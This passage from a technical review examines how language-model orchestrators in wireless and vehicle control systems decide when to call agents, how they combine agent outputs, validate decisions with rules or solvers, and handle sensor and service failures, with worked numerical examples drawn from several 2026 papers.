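Multi-Head Latent Control, the system of Ghasemabadi and colleagues, makes a wider set of decisions. It attaches two small networks to a language model whose own weights stay fixed:

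- The Capability Head reads the final layer's hidden states over the answer the model has written and scores whether the model is up to the task. Below 0.8, a stronger model takes over.
- The Resolution Head reads a middle layer and scores three actions, which are asking for more information, calling a tool and declining to answer. If the highest score exceeds 0.5, the system takes that action. Otherwise the model's direct answer stands.

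The Capability Head was trained on grades that another language model assigned by comparing answers with reference answers. The Resolution Head was trained on When2Call, a benchmark in which each case has one correct action: answering directly, calling a tool, asking for information or refusing.

On AndroidWorld, a set of multi-step phone tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B alone completed 47% of tasks and the 32B version completed 58%. Switching between them with the Capability Head raised this to 60%, with 300 calls to the large model instead of 3,595. Cost fell by 90.7%, counting the small model as free. Switching between Qwen3.5 9B and 27B gave 56%, compared with 59% for the 27B model alone. On When2Call, the Resolution Head raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's choices from 57.9% to 69.5%.

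In the trivia test, the Capability Head triggered a search whenever it judged the model unlikely to know the answer. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 0.672 to 0.778, and its missed searches fell from 328 to 222. These two results appear to be the same measurement, because every model's number of missed searches equals its share of wrong answers multiplied by 1,000.

Some of these heads are too slow for short control cycles. The standard Capability Head needs a complete answer, and a faster version still needs the first 200 tokens, which take two seconds to generate at an assumed 100 tokens a second. In a 300 ms cycle, only a classifier that reads the hidden states before generation is fast enough. All of these methods require access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models seldom offer, and all need retraining when the model changes. The tests used questions, arithmetic and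 phone screens, not sensor data.

### Computing a score or a belief

Another approach takes the choice out of the model's text and puts it into a formula. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Guided Orchestration for Cost-Efficient Tool-Augmented LLM Services*, give each possible action a score:

U = gain − λ₁ × step cost − λ₂ × uncertainty − λ₃ × redundancy.

The system can respond, retrieve a document, call a tool, verify, or stop, and it takes the action with the highest score. An operator can adjust the weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ to make the system use fewer resources or act more cautiously. The redundancy term discourages repeated calls.

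On 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, the formula did worse than ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. The formula's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 0.236, compared with 0.266 for ReAct. It also used 1,294 tokens per question, compared with 547 for ReAct. A version that recognised reworded repeats used 10.6% fewer tokens, but still more than twice as many as ReAct.

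The likely weak point is that the language model itself estimates the gain and the uncertainty. These estimates had correlations of only 0.15 and 0.01, respectively, with the quality of the final answer. The system logs each term, so an engineer can see which one triggered a call, but logging doesn't make the estimates more accurate. A safety-relevant system should take its error rates and delays from test records instead.

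Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the orchestrating layer should follow Bayesian decision theory even if the language models beneath it do not. The controller keeps a probability for each possible state of the world and updates it with every report:

new belief(y) ∝ old belief(y) × p(report | y)^α.

Here y is a possible state, such as "blocked", and p(report | y) is how often the agent gives that report when y is true. The exponent α reduces the influence of unreliable agents. The controller makes another call only if the information is worth more than the call costs.

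For example, suppose the link has a 20% chance of being blocked soon, and that missing a blockage carries a loss of 100 and an unnecessary handover a loss of 10. Without a call, the best choice is to hand over, with an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8. If an agent detects 95% of blockages and raises a false alarm in 5% of clear cases, following its advice gives an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4, so the call reduces the expected loss by 6.6. If the initial chance of a blockage is only 1%, the call reduces it by about 0.46. If each call itself adds a loss of 1, the orchestrator should call in the first case and not in the second. A fixed rule by task type would treat both cases the same way.

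The formula can also produce false confidence when agents' errors are related. One warning from this agent raises the chance of a blockage from 20% to 83%. A second warning from an equally accurate agent raises it to 99% if the two make independent errors. If both use the same camera and make the same mistakes, the correct figure stays at 83%. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend lower values of α for dependent sources. They offer design patterns rather than a tested system, so their case rests on theory. The arithmetic is fast enough for any control cycle, but the builder needs logged outcomes to estimate the agents' error rates.

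### Should ordinary code control the flow?

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue that a program should be the orchestrator instead of a language model. Loops, branches and stopping conditions need exact execution, they argue, which a programming language guarantees but a model that samples its output cannot. In their design, the program decides what runs next and calls the model only for a bounded judgement, such as summarising a page. For example, a model in charge of fetching and summarising eight web pages may skip one or stop early, while a loop in code visits all eight.

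The main argument is that small error rates compound. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, all fifty steps succeed with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. At 0.999 per step, the probability is about 0.95.

The multiplication is exact if 0.99 is the chance of success at each step given that all earlier steps succeeded. If 0.99 is an average over many runs, the multiplication requires errors to be independent, which they often are not. In the extreme case where the model fails on the same 1% of tasks at every step, 99% of runs finish without error.

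Checks and retries can greatly raise the probability that all fifty steps succeed. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and the model then gets one more attempt, which also succeeds 99% of the time. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.9989, and all fifty succeed with probability 0.95. If the second attempt succeeds only half the time, because the model tends to repeat its mistake, the probability for all fifty is 0.76. Retries also take time, and ENWAR 3.0's cycle is too short for a second request.

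Qi and colleagues reply that retries reduce errors but don't eliminate them, and that forcing the output into a valid format does not make the decision correct. Both points are right, but code doesn't remove errors of judgement either. A program that makes fifty calls guarantees that they all happen in the right order, but if the model judges each one correctly 99% of the time, the chance of a perfect run is still 0.61.

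Compounding errors also matter less in a control loop that measures the process again in every cycle. Choosing the wrong beam in one cycle does not prevent the system from choosing the right one in the next, unless the error enters the system's memory or triggers something hard to reverse, such as a handover.

Qi and colleagues report that their agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of its tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, with at most 15 steps per task. The best rival on the public leaderboard scored 80.4% with up to 100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without their program scored 72.1%. These results show that the design can work well, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from moving control into code, because the rivals also differed in their prompts and tools, and the agent targeted only three of the benchmark's domains.

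The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better orchestrator for exploratory work with no known structure. Their design lets the model choose the next stage from a list, while the program enforces the list and a maximum number of steps. ENWAR 3.0's routine cycle has a known structure, so code should call the beam and blockage agents and leave only unforeseen cases to the language model.

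### Testing the choice and weighing its errors

An orchestrator can answer directly when it should call an agent, or make an unnecessary or repeated call. For example, ENWAR 3.0's model called two agents twice in an early priming session. An orchestrator can also call the wrong agent, or call the right one with the wrong arguments. Wrong arguments are hard to notice because the request can still have a valid format, as when a request for a blockage forecast points to camera frames from two seconds ago.

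Choosing and briefing agents remains difficult even for strong models. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could direct teams of other language models through 400 task samples. The best, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5 out of 100, but scored only about 10 on each of two tasks that depend heavily on delegation, diagnosing system failures and a treasure hunt. The models also tended to be worse at combining results than at assigning work. Because the directing models were not allowed to answer or use tools themselves, the benchmark measures how well they delegate but not how well they decide when to delegate.

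To test the choice in a particular system, a builder needs cases with known correct choices:

1. Collect recorded situations with known outcomes, including rare and difficult ones.
2. For each situation, make the orchestrator answer directly several times, then make it call the appropriate agent several times, recording the errors and the time taken.
3. Compute the average loss of each option, counting late answers as late. The option with the lower loss is the correct choice, and if the two are nearly equal, accept either.
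4. Record which agent and which arguments a correct call requires.
5. Let the orchestrator choose freely and compare its choices with the labels.

The labels hold only for one model, one set of agents and one deadline, so the builder must repeat step 2 when any of these changes.

Pairs of similar cases with different correct choices are especially useful, because a model can't do well on them by always or never calling an agent. They are also rare. *AgentAbstain* (2026) compares 14 benchmarks, including itself, and lists only itself as having a paired design. For the blockage question, one case could mention an approaching bus in the text the model receives, and the other could show the bus only in the camera frames. The model could answer the first directly but would need the agent for the second.

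A confusion table then compares the orchestrator's choices with the correct ones. The invented example below covers two orchestrators and 1,000 cases, of which 300 need a call. The penalty is 1 for an unneeded call, 50 for a missed call, and 60 for a call to the wrong agent or with wrong arguments. The last penalty is the highest because the system then acts on a misleading number.

| Orchestrator | Correct choice | Answered directly | Called correctly | Wrong agent or arguments | Total harm |
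|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer | 610 | 90 unneeded | 0 | 90 |
| A | Call | 10 missed | 280 | 10 | 1,100 |
| B | Answer | 680 | 20 unneeded | 0 | 20 |
| B | Call | 60 missed | 230 | 10 | 3,600 |

Choosing an orchestrator by accuracy alone would lead to the wrong choice, because B makes fewer mistakes than A (90 against 110) but does about three times as much harm (3,620 against 1,190).

The harm values depend on the deadline, as the delegation rule does. If the cycle becomes so short that an unneeded call makes the decision late, the harm of that call rises from 1 to 40. A's total then rises to 4,700 and B's to 4,400, so B becomes the better choice. The totals also depend on how often each kind of case occurs. If only 5% of real cases need a call, compared with 30% in the test, the builder should reweight the rows before comparing A and B.

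## Combining agent outputs and checking the decision before it takes effect

Even when the orchestrator calls the right agents, their results can conflict. It must still choose one action and record it in a form that other software can check before the action takes effect.

### What a structured decision should contain

In ENWAR 3.0, the language model writes prose under the eight headings of a report template, including environment status, handover status and predicted beam. Prose suits a human reader, but a program with a few milliseconds to accept or reject a handover needs separate values. The record below describes Nazar and colleagues' example handover, in which the radar was impaired and something blocked the first station's link. The times, cycle number and confidence are invented.

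| Field | Example | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 48,211, sensors read at 14:03:07.200 | The decision belongs to the current cycle |
| Valid until | 14:03:07.500 | A late decision has no effect |
| Action | Hand over to station 2, beam 38 | The action is on the permitted list and the beam number is between 1 and 64 |
| Blockage result | Probability 0.9835, camera-only version, data from 14:03:07.200 | The value is between 0 and 1, the data are fresh, and the version uses no excluded sensor |
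| Power, station 1 | 0.1226 on the dataset's linear scale, beam 40, data from 14:03:07.200 | Both powers have the same unit and time |
| Power, station 2 | 0.1493 on the dataset's linear scale, beam 38, data from 14:03:07.200 | As above |
| Confidence | 0.93, the share of similar past handovers that proved right | The value exceeds the minimum for this action |
| Sensors excluded | Radar, 42.1% impaired, limit 30% | The entry matches the sensor-health classifier's own output |
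| Reasons | Blockage for at least five steps; station 2 stronger | Software can recompute each reason from the logged values |

Each result should be stamped with the time when the sensors took the reading, because the time when the agent finished would hide the age of the data. If a result is two cycles old, a car at 50 km/h has moved 8.3 metres since the reading, which is more than four beam widths at a distance of 20 metres.

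Units matter because the handover rule subtracts one station's power from the other's. In the example, the difference is 0.027 on the linear scale, or 0.86 decibels. If an engineer sets the required margin at 0.5 decibels but the software applies 0.5 to the linear values, the second station will appear too weak and the vehicle will stay connected to its current one.

Time stamps and sources also help explain contradictions. Nazar and colleagues' example gives two different figures for the first station's power. If each figure had a time and an agent beside it, an engineer could tell whether the power changed between readings or one figure is a mistake.

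The program that runs the agents should copy their results directly into the record, so that the language model cannot mistype a number. The model then supplies only the action and the reasons. The record should also state where the confidence value comes from, because Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between a language model's own estimate of its uncertainty and the quality of its answer.

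### Why a valid format is not enough

Builders often require output to fit a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must have and the values each may take. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse in which a small language model reads the state of the system and the operator's request, and must return a configuration that fits a schema.

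A schema check will reject a record that has no action or names a beam the schema doesn't allow, such as beam 95. It can't determine whether beam 12 or beam 38 is the right choice. It also can't detect that an action is missing from a list, and Dang and Gao point out that a well-structured answer can still omit a mandatory one. For example, if an exhausted driver asks for a charging station and the system answers only "navigate to charger", the format is valid but the required fatigue warning is missing.

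ENWAR 3.0's published list of difficult cases includes a wrong decision of this kind. In one case, the LiDAR and GPS have failed, leaving the camera and radar. The stated judgement is to use those two sensors, but the final action listed for the beam is the camera-LiDAR version, and the 85.6% accuracy printed beside it is also for that version. A schema would accept this choice because camera-LiDAR is one of the 15 permitted versions. A rule that compares the selected version with the excluded sensors would reject it.

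Such a rule would apply regularly. In Nazar and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 episodes, 12.9% of the learned policy's selections relied on a degraded sensor. This figure warrants some caution because a simpler comparison policy, which supposedly chose only among versions with healthy sensors, has a figure of 38.7% on the same measure. That figure should be zero unless the measure and the policy define degradation differently.

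The checking software must read the sensor flags directly from the classifier, because a language model that misreads a flag will probably write the same error into its record. A check that compares the record only with itself would miss that error.

### Weighted averages

For several sensors at once, ENWAR 3.0's blockage agent uses one network per sensor. Each network estimates the probability of a blockage, and the agent adds the estimates together with weights:

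P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄.

The weights come from each network's F1 score on validation data. F1 is a single figure that combines the share of blockages a network catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A softmax then turns the four scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)].

Nazar and colleagues don't state the scale of the scores, and this formula is very sensitive to it. They also write that the weights reflect the selection policy's sensor preferences, but the printed formula has no term for them. The weights below are therefore calculated from the published F1 scores alone (camera 98.1%, radar 93.7%, LiDAR 87.9%, GPS 61.7%). The last column applies these weights to an invented case in which only the camera detects an approaching bus. The camera network gives a probability of 0.95, radar and LiDAR 0.30 each,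 and GPS 0.10.

| Scale of the scores | Camera | Radar | LiDAR | GPS | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.94 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the system fails to flag the bus on the first scale but flags it on the other two, even though the only difference is whether the number was written as 0.981, 9.81 or 98.1.

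On the 0 to 1 scale, the GPS network has a fifth of the total weight, although its AUROC of 0.603 is only slightly better than chance. Weights proportional to the F1 scores would give it slightly less, 18%. On the 0 to 100 scale, the camera network alone determines the result, so the other sensors offer no protection if the camera fails and the classifier misses the failure.

The published results fit the first scale better. With a weight of 0.99 on the camera, the four-sensor version would behave almost like the camera alone and score about 98.1%, but it scores 93.1%. Adding GPS to the camera lowers the score from 98.1% to 94.4%, as would be expected if a poor predictor kept too much weight. The unstated policy preference could also explain part of the gap.

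A builder who uses a softmax should tune its scale on validation data. It is also worth testing whether each agent improves the combination, since the best blockage version, at 98.4%, uses only the camera and the radar.

Averaging also can never give a result more certain than the most certain agent. Suppose the prior probability of a blockage is 0.5, and two agents whose errors are independent each put the probability at 0.8. The combined probability should be 0.94, but the average is 0.8.

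### Priority orders and vetoes

Averaging the agents' outputs works for probabilities but often fails for actions. The average of beams 38 and 40 is beam 39, which no agent recommended, and in the handover example the two beams belong to different stations.

One alternative is to give more weight to the agents with safety duties. *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car with four agents, which handle safety, the driving situation, planning and comfort. Language models helped write the driving rules and tune the training beforehand, but they are not used while the car is moving. Each agent's weight is a base value multiplied by a factor for its safety level and by its confidence. If agents conflict, the winner's weight is multiplied by a further 1.3.

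Before applying confidence and that bonus, the weights are 2.5 × 2.0 = 5.0 for safety, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the situation, 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 for planning and 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 for comfort. If all four agents are equally confident, the safety agent has 53% of the total weight. It loses that majority if its confidence drops below about 0.9 while the others are fully confident. If the system averaged target speeds with these weights, a safety agent proposing 10 km/h and three agents proposing 50 km/h would produce 29 km/h.

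Azarafza and colleagues weight the agents' recommendations and add a veto. If the safety agent or the situation agent recommends stopping with enough confidence, the car stops whatever the others recommend. The weights are their assumptions for town driving, and their experiments compare ways of training the steering controller, so there is no evidence yet on whether this way of combining recommendations works better than another.

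Software can combine suggestions without weights by going down a fixed priority list and taking the first action that applies. Dang and Gao merge their agents' suggestions this way, with safety actions first. An engineer can work out in advance what the system will do for any combination of suggestions, which is hard when weights shift with confidence.

The drawback is that the top agent's false alarms always override the other agents. With a 300-millisecond cycle, even a 1% rate of false demands to stop means 120 an hour. Requiring the demand to persist removes most brief errors. In Nazar and colleagues' test of 500 possible handovers, a policy that switched as soon as the conditions held was premature in 41.0% of cases. Waiting for five consecutive steps reduced this to 3.5% and raised the average power gain from 70.6% to 158.2%, compared with 181.6% for a policy with knowledge of the future.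 Waiting adds a delay of up to 1.5 seconds, which is often acceptable for a radio link but not for a car about to hit something.

### Free synthesis by the language model

The orchestrator can also read all the results and write its own conclusion. In *ORCH*, Zhou and Chan (2026) use this method for multiple-choice questions and school mathematics. Three language models each write an analysis of about 500 words, and a merging model reads all three and gives the final answer. For comparison, they also take a majority vote among the three models, with a fixed rule for ties.

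The merging model can choose an answer that none of the three proposed. This can help in a quiz, for example when each analysis rules out a different wrong option. In a control system, however, the final action may be one that no agent computed and no test covered. A builder can prevent this by restricting the model to the candidates the agents returned.

Zhou and Chan call their orchestrator deterministic because its rules are fixed and each model always picks its most probable next token. They acknowledge that a hosted model's answers can still change when the provider updates the model. Such updates would not affect a priority list stored on the roadside computer.

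For ENWAR 3.0, a tuned average suits combining the blockage probabilities, and a fixed rule suits deciding the handover. Free synthesis by the language model is better kept for the written report, where a mistake doesn't trigger a handover.

### Separating the proposal from the check

Any method of combining outputs can produce a bad action. Control engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they wanted to install a better but less trusted controller in a running system. Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which Dang and Gao trace to a 1998 paper by Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan. It has three parts:

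- An advanced controller performs well but may contain errors.
- A baseline controller performs less well, but engineers can establish what it will do.
- Independent switching logic decides which of the two acts.

The switching logic only has to check whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after one more cycle of the advanced controller's commands. This check doesn't require knowing how the advanced controller works. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at a constant 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and the baseline controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres. The car covers another 4.2 metres in a 300-millisecond cycle, so the logic must hand control to the baseline once the gap falls below about 20.3 metres. If the advanced controller could also accelerate, the logic would need a larger gap.

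Dang and Gao describe several later variants. Black-Box Simplex checks the proposed sequence of commands while the system runs, so it requires less knowledge of either controller. Shielding blocks any action that would violate a formal rule about the order of events. SanDRA applies the idea to driving actions proposed by a language model. SanDRA calculates which states the car could reach and removes actions that could break formalised traffic rules.

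These guarantees depend on a model of how the system moves. Braking distance can be calculated from an equation, but there is no comparable equation for how close a tired driver is to danger. Dang and Gao therefore adopt the separation between proposing and checking without claiming the mathematical guarantee. Their checker, like others for language models, is a validator, a separate and usually rule-based check that can reject or amend a decision before it takes effect.

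The ENWAR 3.0 control path that Nazar and colleagues describe has no such check after the language model's final decision. Ordinary code could provide one by comparing the beam number, the age of the data and the sensor flags with their limits, then recomputing the handover condition from the two powers. These few comparisons would take far less than the 10 milliseconds the system has to spare.

### Checking actions with a solver

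*SafeOrchestrate* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general checker for connected devices. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and software splits it into individual behaviours. A language model translates each behaviour into a logical formula and matches its terms to the available sensors and commands. Software then turns the formula into rules, each with a condition and an action, reads the sensors once, and checks each proposed action in two phases.

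One example is a conveyor belt beside a robot arm. The user asks for the belt to move forward if the arm is holding an item, which gives the rule *holding → forward*.

1. The first phase checks the precondition. If the arm holds nothing, the belt stays still.
2. The second phase looks for conflicts. Suppose there is another rule, *obstacle → not forward*, and the arm is holding an item while an obstacle lies on the belt. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together, finds that they can't. The belt stays still.
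3. The second phase also covers safety constraints that engineers add, such as "the emergency stop is not pressed". If someone presses the button, this condition is false, so no action can pass.

The second and third cases block more than the belt, because once the conditions contradict each other, the solver rejects every action it checks against them. If the specification also contained the rule *obstacle → sound alarm*, the solver would block the alarm too. The emergency-stop constraint would likewise block a command to release a trapped hand. If the constraint were written as *emergency stop → not forward*, it would block only the belt. Tests of a validator should therefore check which actions it still permits in an emergency.

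Ashfaq and colleagues compared their system, SafeOrchestrate, with a language model that called the devices directly. Both used GPT-4.1, but an older model wrote SafeOrchestrate's formulas. The eight tasks were simulations of homes, a greenhouse and a robot cell, with ten runs per behaviour. The first measure is the share of required actions carried out. The second compares the whole command sequence with the correct one and penalises missing, extra, wrong and misordered commands. For example, a run that omits one of three required commands but is otherwise correct scores 67%.

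SafeOrchestrate scored 100% on both measures in every task except arriving and leaving home, where one extra lighting command lowered its sequence score to 92%. The direct method's scores varied much more:

| Task | Direct method: required actions | Direct method: sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Lights follow presence | 100% | 100% |
| Air conditioning | 100% | 100% |
| Robot workflow | 80% | 75% |
| Greenhouse | 83% | 87% |
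| Washing machine event | 50% | 50% |
| Doorbell workflow | 17% | 13% |
| Alarm event | 25% | 25% |
| Arriving and leaving home | 80% | 17% |

The direct method handled simple rules well. It failed mostly when it had to wait for an event, carry out steps in order or coordinate several devices. In the last task it carried out most of the required actions but also ran commands for leaving home when the user was arriving. A limit of three tool-calling steps may have lowered its scores on the longer tasks.

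These results provide little evidence about the solver. The evaluation had no safety constraints or conflicting rules, so the solver's main functions appear only in the conveyor example. Rules with several actions skip the solver and require only that their precondition is true. The gains therefore come from the structured translation, the precondition check or both, but Ashfaq and colleagues did not test the two separately. They also did not measure response times, although each request needs several language-model calls.

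The system reads the sensors once per behaviour and not again between actions, so on a real conveyor an item could fall from the arm undetected after the check. The system also deletes words such as "always" and "until" from the formula before checking it, so a request to run the belt until a box arrives may lose its stopping condition.

An unreadable formula or unknown command from the language model has no effect. Ashfaq and colleagues identify the remaining risk as content that is well formed but wrong. For example, if a user asks for cooling above 26 °C and the model writes "below 26", the solver will enforce the wrong rule. The solver's check is independent of the language model only where people have written the constraints.

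### A validator that adds missing actions

Dang and Gao's validator edits the in-car system's list of proposed actions according to rules that people set before the test. It first converts different names for the same action into one name and rejects unknown actions. It then removes forbidden actions, such as clearing a diagnostic fault code, and replaces contradictory window commands with a request for confirmation. Finally, it adds any actions the policy requires in the situation, such as a fatigue warning or a recommendation to have the car serviced.

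The last step matters because a validator that can only block actions can't add one that is missing. Letting it add actions is also risky, since a mistake in its rules then affects the driver directly.

The main test had 150 scenarios, each in three wordings, which gave 450 inputs. Dang and Gao compared the full system with a single call to the same language model and with a multi-agent version that had neither the validator nor the rule-based fallback for failed calls. An input counted as a success if the final actions included everything required and nothing forbidden.

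| | Full system | Multi-agent, no checks | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80.0% | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| All safety requirements met | 87.8% | 28.1% | 25.3% |
| Share of required safety actions included | 94.3% | 45.8% | 44.0% |

Splitting the work among several agents gained only about three points over the single model, so most of the improvement came from elsewhere. To measure the validator's contribution, Dang and Gao removed it and reran 100 of the scenarios. The share of inputs that met all safety requirements fell from 85.0% to 57.3%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 36 percentage points.

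The full system also proposed more actions than were required. Of the 1,226 actions counted in the safety measure, 874 (71.3%) were required, compared with 89.1% for the multi-agent version. The extra actions were not forbidden, and none of the systems intervened on the 90 inputs that needed no safety action. Still, a driver who receives many optional warnings may start to ignore them.

These figures measure how well the validator enforces the policy, but they can't reveal a mistake in the policy itself. Two experts wrote the answer key without seeing any system's output, but they worked from the same policy as the validator. If the policy wrongly omits a warning, the validator won't add it and the answer key won't require it. The experts' first lists of required actions matched exactly in only 67.3% of scenarios, which suggests that the policy also left room for judgement. They settled their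 differences by discussion.

A test would be more independent if its reference answers came from outcomes, as in ENWAR 3.0's beam tests, or from experts who had not seen the policy.

The evidence on forbidden actions is weaker. On 105 inputs that gave the systems a chance to act unsafely, the full system never did and the multi-agent version did 11 times. But the inputs came from only 35 scenarios, each worded three ways, and wordings of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Dang and Gao therefore compared whole scenarios and got a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

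Such a test gives exactly this value when five scenarios differ and all five favour the same system, because 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A sixth scenario favouring that system would have lowered the value to 0.031. The result is consistent with a real reduction, but the test contained too few relevant scenarios to establish one.

### Simulating an action and trying again

Fixed rules aren't always enough to determine whether an action will work. Where engineers have a good model of the process, software can simulate the action first. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model proposes an action, a simulator predicts its effect, and a validator compares the prediction with the limits. If the action fails this check, another model call turns the validator's feedback into a new prompt.

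The first experiment used abstract maps of operating states, with a list of permitted moves between them. The language model had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation, with up to five retries. On the largest maps, with 25 states and 300 moves, GPT-4o's first route was valid in 80% of cases, and retries raised this to 100%. The average time was 4.3 seconds.

Retries helped a small Llama model much less. Its success rate rose from 25% to 30% on the same maps, and it took 37 seconds. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, at least one of six attempts would succeed 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82% of the time. The model mostly repeated routes that the validator had already rejected. Before relying on retries, a builder should measure how often a second attempt succeeds after the first fails. For this task, an ordinary search algorithm would be better because it always finds a valid route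 if one exists.

In the second experiment, a language model set the power of two small heaters to hold their average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. The validator checked that each proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and that the power stayed within limits. On the real equipment, GPT-3.5 had an average error of 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a standard controller. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees, respectively.

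The loop took 34 seconds on average with the real heaters and 12.5 seconds in simulation. The simulated process paused while the model generated its response, but the real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the readings in the prompt went out of date and caused more retries. A system that controls a real process therefore needs to repeat the check on fresh readings just before it acts.

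The prediction should come from a simulator, not from the language model's own reasoning. When the model calculated the heater's temperature itself, its error grew from 0.09 degrees after 3 seconds to 3.31 degrees after 30. Some of its calculations ignored the heat lost to the surroundings.

The design also specifies that a cautious fallback or a human operator takes over when the retries run out. In the experiments, however, the system kept the last route in the map task, whether or not it was valid, and applied the best available action in the heater task. So neither experiment tested the safeguard that matters most when validation keeps failing. In a plant, software should withhold any action that has failed its checks, no matter how many attempts the model has made.

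## Keeping control when sensors, agents or the language model fail

A validator can protect a system only if it has a decision to check and correct facts to check it against. Cameras fog over, agents crash and language-model calls stall, so a builder must also decide in advance what happens when a part fails. Some parts fail with an error message, while others keep running and return wrong values that look normal.

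### Failures and the responses they need

Each kind of failure needs its own response. Repeating a call can overcome a brief network fault, for example, but a frozen sensor will return the same outdated reading.

| Failure | How to detect it | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded sensor | Blur, noise or another signal statistic passes a limit | Exclude the sensor and switch to an agent version that does not use it |
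| Stale data | The time stamp is too old, or the same reading repeats exactly | Discard the reading and treat the sensor as missing |
| Missing agent | The agent does not reply or is not running | Use another version, or the fallback if there is none |
| Wrong agent | The agent or its inputs do not match the task | Have ordinary code call the required agent |
| Malformed output | The record fails the schema check | Retry once if time allows, otherwise use the fallback |
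| Timeout | An independent timer runs out | Start the fallback at once and ignore the late answer |
| Provider outage | Several calls in a row fail | Stop calling, run on local software, and return only after a period of successful test calls |
| Contradictory inputs | Two sources differ by more than their known errors | Take the more cautious action and alert a person; do not average |

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) presents an orchestrator that matches each failure signal to a class and each class to a recovery action, within fixed budgets for attempts, time and cost. On 100 simulated tasks with injected faults, it completed 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for a system that only retried and 93.8% for one that replanned the whole task. With a single recovery attempt, which is closer to the conditions in a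 control loop, it completed 94.0%, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for replanning. The orchestrator handles only failure classes defined in advance, so these results provide little evidence about unforeseen faults.

Retries also need time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses tests in which each retry is set to clear a brief fault half the time. At that rate, up to three retries would clear the fault in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases. A five-minute cycle has room for three retries, but ENWAR 3.0's cycle is too short even for one.

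### How ENWAR 3.0 detects a bad sensor

ENWAR 3.0's sensor-health classifier, which raises the degradation flags, uses simple statistics such as the blur and brightness of camera frames, the density of LiDAR points, the radar's signal-to-noise ratio and the variance of GPS positions. Nazar and colleagues report F1 scores of 99.9% for GPS, 99.6% for the camera, 99.1% for radar and 97.8% for LiDAR. The tests included faults not in the training data, such as dropped frames and several sensors failing together, but all the faults were synthetic.

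Even a classifier that scores 97.8% can raise many false flags if real faults are rare. If it catches 97.8% of LiDAR faults, 97.8% of its flags are right, and 30% of the test windows contain a fault, then it wrongly flags about 0.9% of healthy windows. On a road where the LiDAR is faulty 1% of the time, 10,000 windows would produce about 98 correct flags and 93 false ones. False flags do little harm in ENWAR 3.0, which responds by switching to another agent version, but they would be a serious problem if each one stopped a car.

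Nazar and colleagues set the threshold for a flag at 30% impairment over five time steps. They tried thresholds from 10% to 100% and kept the one that gave the selection policy the highest reward. That reward is based on accuracy and speed and does not include the harm from a missed fault, so a system in which missed faults are dangerous may need a lower threshold.

The rule also takes time to react. If the sensor must be impaired for all five steps, flagging it takes 1.5 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time. Nazar and colleagues' description of the memory module suggests a faster rule, in which more than 30% of the frames in a five-frame window must carry a flag. That requires only two bad frames, which take 0.6 seconds. Under either rule, a sensor that stops sending data should bypass the classifier, because software can detect a missing frame immediately.

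ENWAR 3.0 readmits a sensor when its score drops back below the 30% threshold. Smoothing reduces the effect of brief noise, but a score that hovers around the threshold could still make the system switch repeatedly between agent versions. A lower threshold for readmission, such as 20%, would prevent most of this switching.

Some faults barely change the statistics. A frozen camera may keep returning the same sharp, bright frame. Nazar and colleagues simulated GPS spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals, by adding jitter to the positions. But an attacker who shifted the position smoothly by a metre a second would add little jitter. To catch such faults, software has to look for repeated frames and compare sensors with one another.

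### What each lost sensor costs

For each of the 16 states of the four flags, the table below lists the most accurate published version of each agent that uses only healthy sensors.

| Healthy sensors | Beam version | Top-three accuracy | Blockage version | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Camera, GPS, LiDAR | 88.5% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| Camera, GPS, LiDAR | All three | 88.5% | Camera | 98.1% |
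| Camera, radar, LiDAR | All three | 88.3% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| Camera, GPS, radar | All three | 84.9% | Camera, radar | 98.4% |
| GPS, radar, LiDAR | All three | 83.0% | Radar | 93.7% |
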